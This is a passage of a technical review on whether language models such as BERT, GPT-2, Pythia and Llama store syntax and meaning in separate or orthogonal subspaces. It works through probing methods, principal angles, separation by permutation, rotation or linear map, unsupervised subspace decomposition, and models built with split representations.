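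A small example shows that the conclusion does not follow. Let A and B both be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The two probes use the same three directions with the same weights, so their subspaces are identical. Both products are diagonal with entries 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so their singular values shrink by a factor of four at each step, compared with a factor of two for A.

If the weights in B are reversed to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the direction with the largest weight in one probe has the smallest weight in the other. All three entries of the product are then 0.25. In these two cases, the singular values fall faster when the probes agree.

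If the two probes used perpendicular subspaces, every singular value of ABᵀ would be zero. The size of the product is therefore more informative than the rate at which its singular values fall. If one of the maps is rotated at random, the squared norm of ABᵀ averages ‖A‖²‖B‖²/d, a weighted version of kl/d. In the first example this average is 0.57 and the actual value is 1.07, which correctly indicates that the probes are aligned. With the reversed weights, the actual value is only 0.19.

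The choice between ABᵀ and AᵀB also matters. When a probe maps a vector h to Ah, each row of A is a direction whose dot product with h gives one output. The entries of ABᵀ are the dot products between the rows of A and the rows of B, so ABᵀ compares the directions the two probes use. AᵀB instead pairs the first row of A with the first row of B, the second with the second, and so on. This pairing is arbitrary because the order and orientation of a probe's outputs are arbitrary. The loss depends only on distances or angles between mapped vectors, which do not change when all the outputs are rotated together.

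For example, suppose that the rows of both A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so that both probes use only the first coordinate. AᵀB then has a singular value of 1. Rotating the outputs of A by 90 degrees moves its nonzero row into second place, and AᵀB becomes zero, although A still uses exactly the same direction as B. ABᵀ has a singular value of 1 both times. (If one writes vectors as rows and multiplies them by the matrix on the right, the two products change places.)

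Coenen and colleagues plotted both products, so one of their plots compares the right directions. But they compared that product's singular values only with those of A and B, not with those of products of randomly rotated maps, and they did not say which version of BERT the syntax probe came from. The two subspaces may well be close to orthogonal, but the published comparison provides little evidence of this.

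### Probes that share one rotation

Limisiewicz and Mareček designed their probes so that one can compare the subspaces directly. They started from the fact that any matrix B can be written as

B = UDVᵀ,

where U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the space, and D is diagonal. U acts last, on the outputs, so it doesn't affect any distance and can be dropped. What remains is a rotation Vᵀ of the original space and a list s of scaling factors, one per axis. The squared distance between two words is then

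‖s ⊙ Vᵀ(h_i − h_j)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. This is the structural probe in a different form. But now one can train several probes with the same rotation V and give each task its own s. An axis belongs to a task's subspace if its scaling factor is not close to zero, and because all tasks use the same perpendicular axes, two tasks with no axis in common have orthogonal subspaces.

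The probes were trained to predict depth and distance in four structures: dependency trees, the WordNet hypernymy tree, the order of words in the sentence, and random trees as a control. A penalty kept the matrix V close to orthogonal. Most scaling factors shrank to nearly zero without a further penalty, so it was easy to tell which axes a task used.

The table shows the best correlation between predicted and true values across BERT-large's 24 layers. The random trees are scored on the training data. The last column shows the number of axes each task used in layer 16 when all eight tasks shared a rotation.

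| Task | No rotation | Own rotation | Shared rotation | Axes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 62 |
| Dependency distance | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 126 |
| Hypernymy depth | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 20 |
| Hypernymy distance | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 131 |
| Position | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 14 |
| Distance between positions | 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 70 |
| Random-tree depth | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 131 |
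| Random-tree distance | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 262 |

A probe without a rotation can only reweight BERT's individual neurons, and it does much worse. We would expect this if linguistic subspaces don't line up with neurons.

### Shared axes and chance

When two subspaces are spanned by axes chosen from the same set, every principal angle is either 0 or 90 degrees, so the overlap score is the number of axes they share. This count can be compared directly with kl/1,024, the average number that random choices of the same sizes would share. Each cell in the table below gives the number of shared axes in layer 16, followed by the random average in brackets.

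| Pair of structures | Depth probes | Distance probes |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency and hypernymy | 0 (1.2) | 0 (16.1) |
| Dependency and position | 10 (0.8) | 23 (8.6) |
| Dependency and random trees | 23 (7.9) | 30 (32.2) |
| Hypernymy and position | 0 (0.3) | 7 (9.0) |
| Hypernymy and random trees | 1 (2.6) | 19 (33.5) |
| Position and random trees | 13 (1.8) | 50 (17.9) |

The zero overlap between the two depth probes means little, because random sets of 62 and 20 axes out of 1,024 would share no axes more than a quarter of the time. The zero overlap between the distance probes is far more striking, because random sets of 126 and 131 axes would have no overlap in fewer than one in ten million draws. The depth probe for each structure also shares no axes with the distance probe for the other, whereas chance would give 7.9 and 2.5 shared axes on average. These four results are not independent,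 because the distance probes also use most of the depth probes' axes.

The random trees serve as a control because they have nothing to do with syntax. Their probes share between 21 and 30 axes with the dependency probes, compared with 8 to 32 expected by chance, so the method does not simply give each task its own axes. The overlap between dependency and position is well above chance. Limisiewicz and Mareček say this is because one can often infer dependency links from word positions.

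The shared rotation could force the result, because it limits the probes to axes that are identical or perpendicular. If the best directions for syntax and hypernymy met at 45 degrees, the joint probes could not represent both exactly and would be less accurate than separate ones. Sharing a rotation lowered the correlations by only about 0.01, so perpendicular axes seem to suit BERT's vectors well.

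However, the axes assigned to a task are the ones its probe uses, and other axes may also contain relevant information. Trained alone, the hypernymy distance probe used 263 dimensions; with the shared rotation, it used 131 and did almost as well. With a strong penalty on the number of axes, a probe using a single dimension reached a correlation of 0.82 with dependency depth. BERT's vectors therefore seem to contain much redundant information, and the joint probes may have found two perpendicular subspaces among many that would work. Training a new syntax probe on only the 131 hypernymy axes would test this. If it succeeded, those axes would contain syntactic information that the original syntax probe didn't use.

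The choice of task probably helped as well. The hypernymy distances were only between two nouns or two verbs, so the probe didn't need to represent the noun-verb distinction. This is the lexical distinction that matters most to syntax, and including it might have produced some shared axes.

The separation also depends on the layer. Hypernymy and dependency were disjoint in layers 6 and 16, less clearly separated in the first layer, and almost entirely mixed in the last. Limisiewicz and Mareček note that their loss, unlike the original structural probe's, is not convex. Training could therefore find different axes in different runs. The correlations hardly varied over six runs, but the published axis counts have no measure of spread.

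In a follow-up, *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) tested whether different languages use the same subspaces in multilingual BERT. They trained probes on nine languages, including Arabic, Basque, Chinese and Finnish. They compared a separate probe for each language, shared scaling factors with a separate rotation for each language, and a single probe for all languages.

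The second arrangement did about as well as the first. The single probe lowered the average correlation for dependency distance from 0.83 to 0.81, with almost no loss for English and a loss of 0.04 for Chinese. For hypernymy depth, the average loss was 0.08, but the loss for Arabic was 0.31. Losses tended to be larger for languages less similar to English in structure. The model seems to use nearly the same subspaces for similar languages and rotated versions of them for others.

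This work does not repeat the orthogonality test in other languages. The dependency probes used the seventh layer and the hypernymy probes used the fifth, because those were the layers where each performed best. An angle between subspaces of two different layers has no clear meaning.

### Subspaces within subspaces

Related linguistic properties can share directions. If every property had its own perpendicular subspace, a network with 768 dimensions could quickly run out of dimensions. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace of BERT or ELMo that was enough for a task. They trained a linear map to d dimensions together with a small nonlinear classifier, and increased d until the accuracy was within five points of the best they could reach.

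Ten dimensions or fewer were enough to tell apart 45 parts of speech or 45 types of dependency relation. Finding the word that another word depends on took up to 21 dimensions. When arbitrary labels replaced the parts of speech or relation types, the classifier usually needed between 64 and 512 dimensions and still did worse, so not just any labelling would produce a small subspace.

These subspaces are also nested. Hernandez and Andreas found a smaller subspace within the part-of-speech subspace that was enough to distinguish kinds of noun, and another within that for kinds of proper noun. Verbs showed a similar pattern. The noun and verb subspaces had roughly half as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace. All the principal angles between a subspace and one nested inside it are zero, so the properties are far from orthogonal even though each has its own subspace.

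Some nesting is unavoidable, because a subspace that distinguishes all parts of speech must also distinguish singular from plural nouns. The finding is that the narrower task needs fewer dimensions, except in BERT's starting vectors and its first and fourth layers, where the part-of-speech subspace contained no smaller subspace for nouns.

Hernandez and Andreas then deleted two of these subspaces from BERT's final layer, one with four dimensions for nouns and one with three for verbs. BERT had to fill in either the subject or the verb in sentences where the two must agree, such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Deleting the noun subspace made BERT less able to choose between "author" and "authors" but hardly affected its choice between "is" and "are". Deleting the verb subspace did the reverse. Deleting the noun subspace lowered the probability BERT gave to nouns of any kind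 in the subject position only from 0.85 to 0.82.

This is a double dissociation in a language model's predictions, but it is between two grammatical distinctions rather than between grammar and meaning. It could also occur without the model specifically separating the two distinctions. Random subspaces of three and four dimensions in a 768-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.016, so deleting one would barely affect the other.

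The redundancy in BERT's vectors complicates comparisons between such small subspaces. If several different six-dimensional subspaces are each enough to recover the part of speech, two runs of the same probe could find different ones. One should therefore measure the overlap between two syntax probes trained on different sentences before interpreting a low overlap between syntax and meaning. If both overlaps are low, the comparison reflects the probes more than the network.

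### Angles depend on how one measures them

All these angles use the ordinary dot product, or inner product, in the network's own coordinates. But the scale of a coordinate can be partly a matter of convention. Suppose a network's vectors have two coordinates, and a syntax probe computes their sum while a meaning probe computes their difference. The probe directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular.

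If we now double the first coordinate of every vector and halve the weights the next layer applies to it, the network's output stays the same. To return the same values as before, the probes must use the directions (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Their dot product is −0.75 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so the cosine is −0.6 and the two lines meet at about 53 degrees. The syntax and meaning directions are no longer perpendicular, even though the vectors carry the same information.

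In a real transformer, this change would have some effect. A transformer rescales each vector to a standard size before most of its operations, and doubling one coordinate would alter the result. This is some reason to treat the ordinary dot product as the natural choice, but other choices are also reasonable.

Angles can also be measured in the whitened space that LEACE uses, where they reflect correlations. In the earlier example, the syntax and meaning coordinates of the ten nouns have a correlation of 0.6, so the two probes meet at 53 degrees in the whitened space instead of 90. A researcher can use the ordinary angle to check whether projecting out one probe's direction would change the other probe's reading, and the whitened angle to check whether knowing one property helps to predict the other.

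Another alternative is the causal inner product, which Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed in 2024. It is defined so that two concepts are perpendicular whenever each can vary independently of the other. A word's language and its grammatical or natural gender meet this condition, since one can change "king" to "queen" without changing the language, or to its French equivalent without changing the gender. Park et al. estimate this inner product from the covariance of the vectors that a model uses to score its output words.

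If the inner product is defined so that concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular directions, it is circular to conclude that a network separates two such concepts because their directions are perpendicular. Finding that syntax and meaning are perpendicular is informative only if the inner product was derived from other data, such as the covariance of the output vectors.

Whether two subspaces share a direction does not depend on the inner product. Rescaling or shearing the space cannot create or remove a shared direction, so the test that adds up dimensions gives the same result in any coordinates, provided that the dimensions are exact. If two subspaces share no direction, some linear map makes them perpendicular. This helps explain why Saha and colleagues found a cleaner separation when they allowed stretching as well as rotation.

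### Larger models

The clearest measurements of principal angles in a recent large model compare different kinds of meaning with each other. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) adapted the polar probe from syntax to the relations a text describes. They gave Llama 3 8B short descriptions from five domains: the order of numerical variables, the layout of objects, family trees, metro maps and social interactions. One description might place a ball to the left of a plane and below a shirt.

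A list of the same objects in a fixed order followed the description, and the probe used the vectors of the words in this list. Adding the probe's direction for a type of relation to a vector changed how likely the model was to correctly answer a question about that relation, so the model appears to use this information.

To compare domains, Diego-Simón and colleagues took the directions for each domain's relation types and computed the average squared cosine of the principal angles. The subspaces were largely disjoint, except for a pronounced overlap between spatial layout and numerical order. Numerical order has only one relation type and spatial layout has two, and a random line and a random plane in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.0005. The overlap is therefore more informative than the low scores, which are expected by chance for such small subspaces. It suggests that the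 model represents "greater than" partly in the way it represents "above" or "to the right of".

The comparison did not include a syntax probe, although the same method had already produced one. The social domain would be a good one to compare with syntax. Its descriptions mix active and passive sentences, such as "The pilot follows the teacher" and "The farmer is helped by the teacher", so the grammatical subject is not always the one who acts. By training a syntactic polar probe on the same layer, one could measure the angle between the directions that represent the subject of a sentence and the one who acts.

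One could also compute principal angles between the two sets of centroids from DeepSeek-V3, but the 96 syntactic centroids could look far from orthogonal to the semantic ones even if the two sets were unrelated. The model's vectors have 7,168 numbers. If the roughly 2,000 semantic centroids span a 2,000-dimensional subspace, a random direction would have an average squared cosine of 0.28 with it, or a typical angle of 58 degrees. A fairer comparison would first reduce the semantic centroids to the few directions along which they vary most, and then compare the angles with those for random subspaces of the same size.

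## How far a representation must be transformed before syntax and meaning separate

A linear map that separates syntax from meaning reveals little about a network unless we know how much the map has to transform the representation. If it only has to reorder the neurons, the network already keeps syntax and meaning in different neurons. But if it has to stretch some directions hundreds of times more than others, the map itself may create much of the separation. Saha and colleagues measure the required transformation on a three-level scale.

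### Three levels of separation

Their method multiplies a vector h by a square matrix Q and cuts the result into three blocks of coordinates:

Qh = (z_syn, z_sem, z_res).

The first two blocks should contain the syntax and the meaning. The residual block, z_res, holds everything else. Without it, Q would have to map this information into the first two blocks.

The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

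- **Permutation:** Q can only reorder the coordinates, so syntax and meaning have to be in different neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** Q can rotate the space, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- **Linear:** Q can be any invertible matrix with a bounded condition number, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any direction divided by the smallest.

A network that passes one level also passes the less strict ones, but not necessarily the stricter ones. Suppose a network with two neurons has to store a syntactic quantity s and a semantic quantity m. For one word, s is 2 and m is 3.

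| The neurons store | Vector | Permutation | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s and m | (2, 3) | passes | passes | passes |
| s + m and m − s | (5, 1) | fails | passes | passes |
| s + m and m | (5, 3) | fails | fails | passes |
| s + m and 2(s + m) | (5, 10) | fails | fails | fails |

In (5, 1), both neurons mix the two quantities. Taking the dot product with (1, −1) gives 2s, and taking it with (1, 1) gives 2m. These two directions are perpendicular, so a 45-degree rotation separates the quantities.

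The earlier network represented "dog" as (5, 3, 4), and dropping the unrelated third coordinate leaves (5, 3). The network's two probe directions lie on lines that meet at 45 degrees, so no rotation can align both with the coordinate axes. The map that sends (a, b) to (a − b, b) separates s and m, giving (2, 3).

The bound on the condition number stops the map from amplifying faint traces. If the second neuron stored only a hundredth of m, the vector would be (5, 0.03). A map could still recover m by multiplying the second coordinate by 100, but it would also multiply any noise in that coordinate by 100. Its condition number would be about 200, compared with 2.6 for the map in the previous example.

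### Training the two blocks

Saha and colleagues train Q on triples of a sentence, a paraphrase and a syntactic twin. Each block has its own contrastive loss, similar to the one Liu and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT. The semantic block's loss pulls a sentence towards its paraphrase and away from other training sentences, and the syntactic block's loss does the same with the twin. This method trains both blocks together and Q loses no information, whereas the triplet method of 2020 trained only a syntactic map and discarded the other dimensions.

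The training data were 3,900 paraphrase pairs from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a twin for each. The team averaged the token vectors from the model's second-to-last layer. Because the blocks use different coordinates, a rotation produces perpendicular subspaces for any network. The evidence for separation is therefore how well the blocks work when Q can only rotate.

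For testing, Gemini wrote 70 paraphrases and 70 twins for each of 627 new sentences. The semantic task hides one paraphrase among 70 twins, and the syntactic task hides one twin among 70 paraphrases. The team looked for each sentence's nearest neighbour in each block. Syntactic selectivity is

(a − b)/a,

where a is the syntactic block's accuracy on the syntactic task and b is the semantic block's accuracy on the same task. It is 0 if the blocks do equally well and 1 if the semantic block always fails. Semantic selectivity is the same calculation with the roles reversed. Each cell below gives syntactic selectivity first and semantic selectivity second.

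| Model | Permutation | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

The paper's running text attributes the middle row to GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption and the appendix both give it as Pythia 410M.

Reordering neurons does little to separate syntax from meaning, which agrees with Limisiewicz and Mareček's finding that probes without a rotation do badly on BERT. Rotation accounts for most of the separation. In Pythia 410M, it does as well as the general map on meaning and nearly as well on syntax. In the other two models, the general map raises semantic selectivity by a further 0.24 and 0.30, so rotation is less sufficient than the Pythia 410M result alone suggests.

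The general map might produce these gains over a rotation even if the syntactic and semantic subspaces were perpendicular. A nearest-neighbour search depends on the relative size of the coordinates, and the general map can shrink a large irrelevant direction within a block, while a rotation can't. One could check this by allowing a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate, as in Limisiewicz and Mareček's probes.

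The team also used the blocks to predict brain activity in people reading the test sentences. The semantic block predicted activity in language areas better than the syntactic block, but the original vectors did better than either.

### What the retrieval test can miss

Selectivity is a ratio, so it does not measure how often a block finds the right sentence. Accuracies of 64% and 4% give a score of 0.94, and so do 32% and 2%.

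A high score also doesn't mean that a block is free of the other property. Suppose the semantic block stores (10m, s), where m represents meaning and s represents syntax. A sentence with m = 1 and s = 1 is then at (10, 1). A paraphrase with a different structure might be at (10, 0), which is 1 away, and a sentence with the same structure but a different meaning might be at (20, 1), which is 10 away. The paraphrase is always closer, so the block fails the syntactic task every time and syntactic selectivity is a perfect 1. Yet a probe could read s exactly from the block's second coordinate.

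The training loss discourages such leakage only where paraphrases differ in structure. The prompt for the test paraphrases asked for different wording but not for different structure. Two of the published examples have the same template: "A library contains a curated collection of books, documents, and media" and "A library holds a concentrated collection of books, documents, and media".

Paraphrases also share vocabulary, as researchers had found with earlier methods. The team argue that this is less of a problem for syntax, because twins rarely have the same token at the same position. But one of their examples pairs "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" with "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". Both sentences have "through", "their" and "when" in the same positions, so a block that tracked function words and their order could do well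 on such pairs.

### Deleting a block from a working network

A double dissociation requires an intervention, and Saha and colleagues intervened only on small recurrent networks. One of their tasks gives a network of 256 units noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal for which one to report. At each time step, they applied Q, set one block to zero, undid Q and let the network continue. The table shows average accuracy over ten networks with a linear map. Guessing would give 50%.

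| Block deleted | Motion task | Colour task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The team summarise such results with a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the difference is negative. The average intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the average unintended drops are 3.6 and 2.6. These averages give an index of 31.4 − 3.6 = 27.8 points, or 0.28. With permutations and rotations, the index was close to zero for every block size they tried. These networks therefore separate the two tasks only at the linear level.

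The level of transformation needed depends on the network. In another experiment, the team trained networks on 11 tasks and compared two of the tasks that have no computation in common. With one type of unit, even ranking the neurons by how strongly they responded to each task gave an index of 0.59. With another type, the index was 0.08 for permutations, 0.37 for rotations and 0.47 for linear maps.

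Deleting the residual block lowered scores on both the motion and the colour task by about 15 points, so it contains information that both tasks depend on. A residual block in a language model could likewise contain information that syntax and meaning share, and a good score for the other two blocks would not show this.

The same networks show why the language results need to be tested by intervention. Using ordinary regression, the team found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence well and another that predicted the strength of the colour evidence well, with R² values (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) of about 0.77. Deleting either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The retrieval scores for language models also measure what can be read from the vectors, and the models may not depend on the same subspaces. Saha's team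 name interventions on vision and language models as a natural next step.

### Could the map create the split?

Pythia 410M has vectors of 1,024 numbers, so a general Q has about a million entries, far more than the number of training pairs. A map this flexible might impose a split that the network does not have. Testing on new sentences from a different source rules out simple memorisation, and the appendix describes several further controls:

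- For each motion-and-colour network, the team tried 100 random maps with the same stretching factors as the trained map. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the trained maps. Maps trained on shuffled targets reached 0.010.
- In the 11-task networks, they tried to separate tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best index for such pairs was 0.052, compared with 0.704 for unrelated tasks.
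- In Swin-Base, an image model, they separated the content of pictures from their artistic style. After they shuffled the labels, selectivity fell to about zero.
- They also tried to separate an image's content from its category, using handwritten digits. This should be impossible, because the exact content determines which digit it is. Selectivity for category was −0.08, compared with 0.57 for style.

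Together, these controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone produces the separation, but the team ran none of them on a language model. The shuffled-label control would be easy to add by pairing each sentence with a random "paraphrase" and a random "twin".

The appendix also shows that the bound on stretching can be loose in practice. When the team varied the block sizes in the image model, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. They report that separation succeeded across a wide range of condition numbers, so extreme stretching does not seem necessary, at least for images.

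### Partitions that use no linguistic labels

These controls show that a map can't find every split one asks for, but not that syntax and meaning are the parts a network most naturally divides into. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) looks for natural parts without specifying what they should contain.

The starting point is that many properties can take only one value at a time. For example, the previous word cannot be both "the" and "a". A network can store all the values of such a property in one small subspace without interference, because they never occur together. Properties that vary independently should have orthogonal subspaces, since their values can occur together and would otherwise interfere.

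The method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the space and cuts it into blocks. It then searches for the rotation that minimises

(1/N) Σ over blocks Σ over vectors (distance to the nearest neighbour within the block),

where N is the number of vectors. To see why this works, suppose that s and m can each be 0, 1 or 2, and that we have one vector (s, m) for each of the nine combinations. Three vectors share each value of s, so in the first coordinate every vector has a neighbour at distance 0. The same is true of m, and the total is 0.

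Rotating the space by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (s + m)/√2 and (m − s)/√2. Only one vector has s + m = 0, and its nearest neighbour in that coordinate is 0.71 away. The same is true at the other three extremes, and the total rises to 0.31. Minimising the distance therefore recovers the original axes without labels for either property.

The method also sets the block sizes during training. It starts with small blocks of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between them, which measures how much can be learned about one block from another. If two blocks share too much information for their size, it merges them and continues training.

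Huang and Hahn tested the blocks on five pieces of information that GPT-2 is known to use in particular tasks, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. They replaced the contents of one block at a time with its contents from an altered input, and measured how much the model's output changed. They summarized how unevenly the effect was spread across blocks with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and near 1 if a single block accounts for nearly all of the effect. The coefficient averaged 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random rotation.

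In one layer of GPT-2, the blocks that the team could interpret represented the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Topic is a kind of meaning, but a token's identity gives information about both its meaning and its likely word class, so these blocks do not separate syntax from meaning.

This is only weak evidence that GPT-2 has no such division. The method looks for parts that are statistically independent, but syntax and meaning are correlated in ordinary text. In the earlier example of ten nouns, the two coordinates have mutual information of 0.28 bits even though they lie on perpendicular axes, so the method could merge them. The starting blocks also had at least 32 dimensions, while Hernandez and Andreas needed ten or fewer to distinguish parts of speech in BERT. A subspace that small would share a block with other information. Huang and Hahn expect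 finer partitions to be possible, and found no clear interpretation for some of the smaller blocks.

The method did find something close to a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small decoder. The prompts stated that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then asked the model to complete the same sentence. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. Altering one block affected the use of recalled knowledge but not copying, and altering another did the reverse. Interventions on language models can therefore produce the pattern that Saha's team looked for in recurrent networks, but here it separates two sources of knowledge rather than syntax and meaning.

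### Networks with the separation built in

Researchers can also build separate subspaces into a network instead of searching for them. In *Explicitly Modeling Syntax in Language Model improves Generalization*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2020) did this with a recurrent language model that parses each sentence as it processes the words. They were motivated by the autonomy of syntax, which lets people recognise "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical.

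In the split version of their model, each vector has a semantic segment of 300 numbers and a syntactic segment of 100. Where an ordinary layer would multiply the whole vector by one matrix, this one computes

y_sem = W₁x_sem + W₂x_syn and y_syn = W₃x_syn.

In these layers, the syntactic segment can affect the semantic segment, but not the reverse. The parser reads both segments because meaning can help resolve ambiguous structures, but training on its errors adjusts only the syntactic segment. The semantic segment may therefore still contain a lot of syntax.

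The team trained the split model and an otherwise similar unsplit one on the Penn Treebank, then tested both on six other collections of English text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. The split model did better on four collections and worse on two. Its largest gain was a perplexity of 269.8, compared with 282.6 for the unsplit model, and its other gains were below 1%. It parsed slightly less accurately on five of the six collections, and it passed 58.1% of a set of grammatical tests, compared with 61.4% for the unsplit model. The unsplit model also did better on text like its training data.

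Shen and colleagues describe this as consistent evidence that separation improves generalisation to new kinds of text, but the gains are small and uneven. The split model may be at a slight disadvantage because it leaves out the connections from meaning to syntax and so has fewer parameters. In a similar configuration, it had 16.4 million and the unsplit model had 17.8 million.

The transformer encoder in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* gives each token a semantic vector of 720 numbers and a positional vector of 48. Both contribute to the attention weights, and both enter the feed-forward part of each layer, which updates the two vectors separately. The encoder predicts masked words from the semantic vector alone.

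On the Flash-Holmes probing tasks, it scored slightly higher than a conventional encoder of the same total width on syntax (0.75 vs. 0.73) and semantics (0.46 vs. 0.43), but lower on morphology (0.60 vs. 0.63). Of all the encoders compared, it scored best or tied for best on 42 of 65 linguistic phenomena. These were small models with six layers, so the gains may not carry over to larger ones.

The separation keeps word prediction from erasing positional information. In a conventional encoder with learned positions, a linear probe predicting which sentence of a document a token belongs to had an R² of 0.79 in the second-to-last layer but only 0.23 in the last. A variant of the new encoder that used both vectors to predict words also lost positional information in its last layer. A similar effect could explain why Limisiewicz and Mareček found dependency and hypernymy almost entirely mixed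 in BERT's last layer.

The positional vector mostly encodes the layout of the document, such as where one sentence ends and the next begins, so it is not a syntactic vector. A word's place within its own sentence matters more to grammar, but the network stores it in the semantic vector. In the fifth of the six layers, a probe predicting this place reached an R² of 0.73 from the semantic vector and 0.06 from the positional one.

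## Features that are both grammatical and meaningful

A designer who gives a network separate vectors for syntax and meaning has to decide where to put properties that matter to both. The plural in "dogs", for example, means there is more than one dog, and it also requires the verb "bark" instead of "barks".

### The argument for shared directions

Properties like this are the basis of an argument that full separation is impossible:

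1. Some features serve both grammar and meaning.
2. A model that uses a feature for both has reason to store it only once.
3. The direction that stores it then belongs to both the syntactic and the semantic subspace. The two subspaces cannot be orthogonal, and deleting either one damages the other.

Number is one such feature. Another is animacy (whether a noun names a living thing), which in English affects the choice between "the teacher who" and "the lamp which". A third is who did what to whom. In "The dog bit the man", the dog is both the grammatical subject and the agent (the one who acts).

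Grammar and meaning often need slightly different features. "Scissors" takes a plural verb but can refer to one object, while "furniture" takes a singular verb and usually refers to several. In "The man was bitten by the dog", the subject is the man but the agent is the dog. A model that stored only one value for both grammatical and semantic number, or for both subject and agent, would get these cases wrong, so there is some reason to expect models to store two features that usually agree.

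Storing a feature once instead of twice also saves very little space, because a feature with two values needs only one of a model's hundreds or thousands of dimensions. One reply to the argument is therefore that a model may store two copies, one for grammar and one for meaning.

The vectors alone may not reveal whether a model uses one feature for both grammar and meaning or stores a separate copy for each. Let p be 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. Suppose one network stores (p, 0) and uses the first coordinate for both verb agreement and meaning, while another stores (p, p) and uses the first coordinate for agreement and the second for meaning. In each network, all the vectors lie on a single line, so rotating and rescaling one set gives the other. The networks otherwise differ only in how their later layers use the vectors.

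Deleting number with an ordinary probe doesn't distinguish them either. In the second network, the probe would learn the direction (1, 1), and projecting it out would leave (0, 0). This would remove both copies and harm both tasks, just as if the storage were shared. Deleting only the direction that agreement uses, (1, 0), does distinguish the networks. It leaves (0, p) in the second network, so the copy used for meaning survives, but it leaves (0, 0) in the first, where both tasks lose number.

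Words like "scissors" could help find the right direction, because the two copies would have different values for them. Damage in both directions would also be a sign of sharing, but the centroid ablations by Acevedo and colleagues caused clear damage in only one, so they are not good evidence of a shared feature.

Shared storage also differs from two other kinds of overlap. The first is correlated use, where a model stores two properties separately but uses one as a clue to the other or needs both for the same prediction. The second is correlated data, where the properties tend to occur together in the text, so a probe can infer one from the other whether or not the model does.

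### Overlap that comes from the text

Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity*, provide a way to estimate how much overlap comes from the text. They trained language models on two reduced versions of a collection of novels. The semantic version kept only the content words. The syntactic version replaced every word and punctuation mark with its part of speech, morphological properties and the number of phrases that end at that point.

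The team trained GPT-2 and GloVe on each version, ran *The Little Prince* through the models and used linear classifiers to predict each word's syntactic or semantic category. Chance accuracy was 16% on both tasks. With the models trained on content words, the classifiers reached over 80% for semantic category, but also 45% for syntactic category. With the models trained on syntactic properties, they reached over 95% for syntactic category and about 25% for semantic category.

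A model trained only on content words can't have learned vectors that support the full grammar of English, because its training text had no function words. Its vectors still reveal syntactic categories, because knowing the word narrows down its class. Knowing the class reveals less about the meaning, since thousands of words with unrelated meanings are plural nouns. This explains why syntax is 29 points above chance in the semantic models, while meaning is only 9 points above chance in the syntactic ones.

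These results mostly reflect correlated data. A few features that are both grammatical and meaningful probably contribute too, since content words have endings such as the plural "-s", and morphological properties normally include number. We should expect a probe to recover some syntax from a supposedly semantic subspace even if the separation is as good as the text allows, so recovering it is not evidence of shared storage. The same correlation caused INLP to delete a perpendicular meaning axis in the earlier example of ten nouns.

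### Who did what to whom

Most people can guess who did the chopping from the words "chef", "onion" and "chopped" alone. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, examined sentences in which such guesses are wrong. For each layer of BERT, they trained a small nonlinear probe to tell subjects from objects, using 864 nouns of each kind from parsed text.

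They called a noun prototypical if a probe could predict its role from its context-free vector. By definition, then, that probe is right about every prototypical noun and wrong about all the others. The interesting question is what happens in the layers above:

| Layers | Prototypical nouns | Non-prototypical nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest layers | Accurate | Mostly wrong, because word meaning dominates |
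| Rest of the first half | Accurate | Gradually improving |
| After the middle | Accurate | Accurate |

Most nouns in ordinary text are prototypical, so the average accuracy is high in every layer and hides this change. GPT-2 behaved similarly.

Papadimitriou and colleagues then swapped subjects and objects to produce sentences like "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so a probe can only get both right if the vectors reflect word order. In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions accurately. Rough position in the sentence was not enough, since accuracy on non-prototypical nouns was close to chance when the team shuffled words by up to two places and trained new probes on the result.

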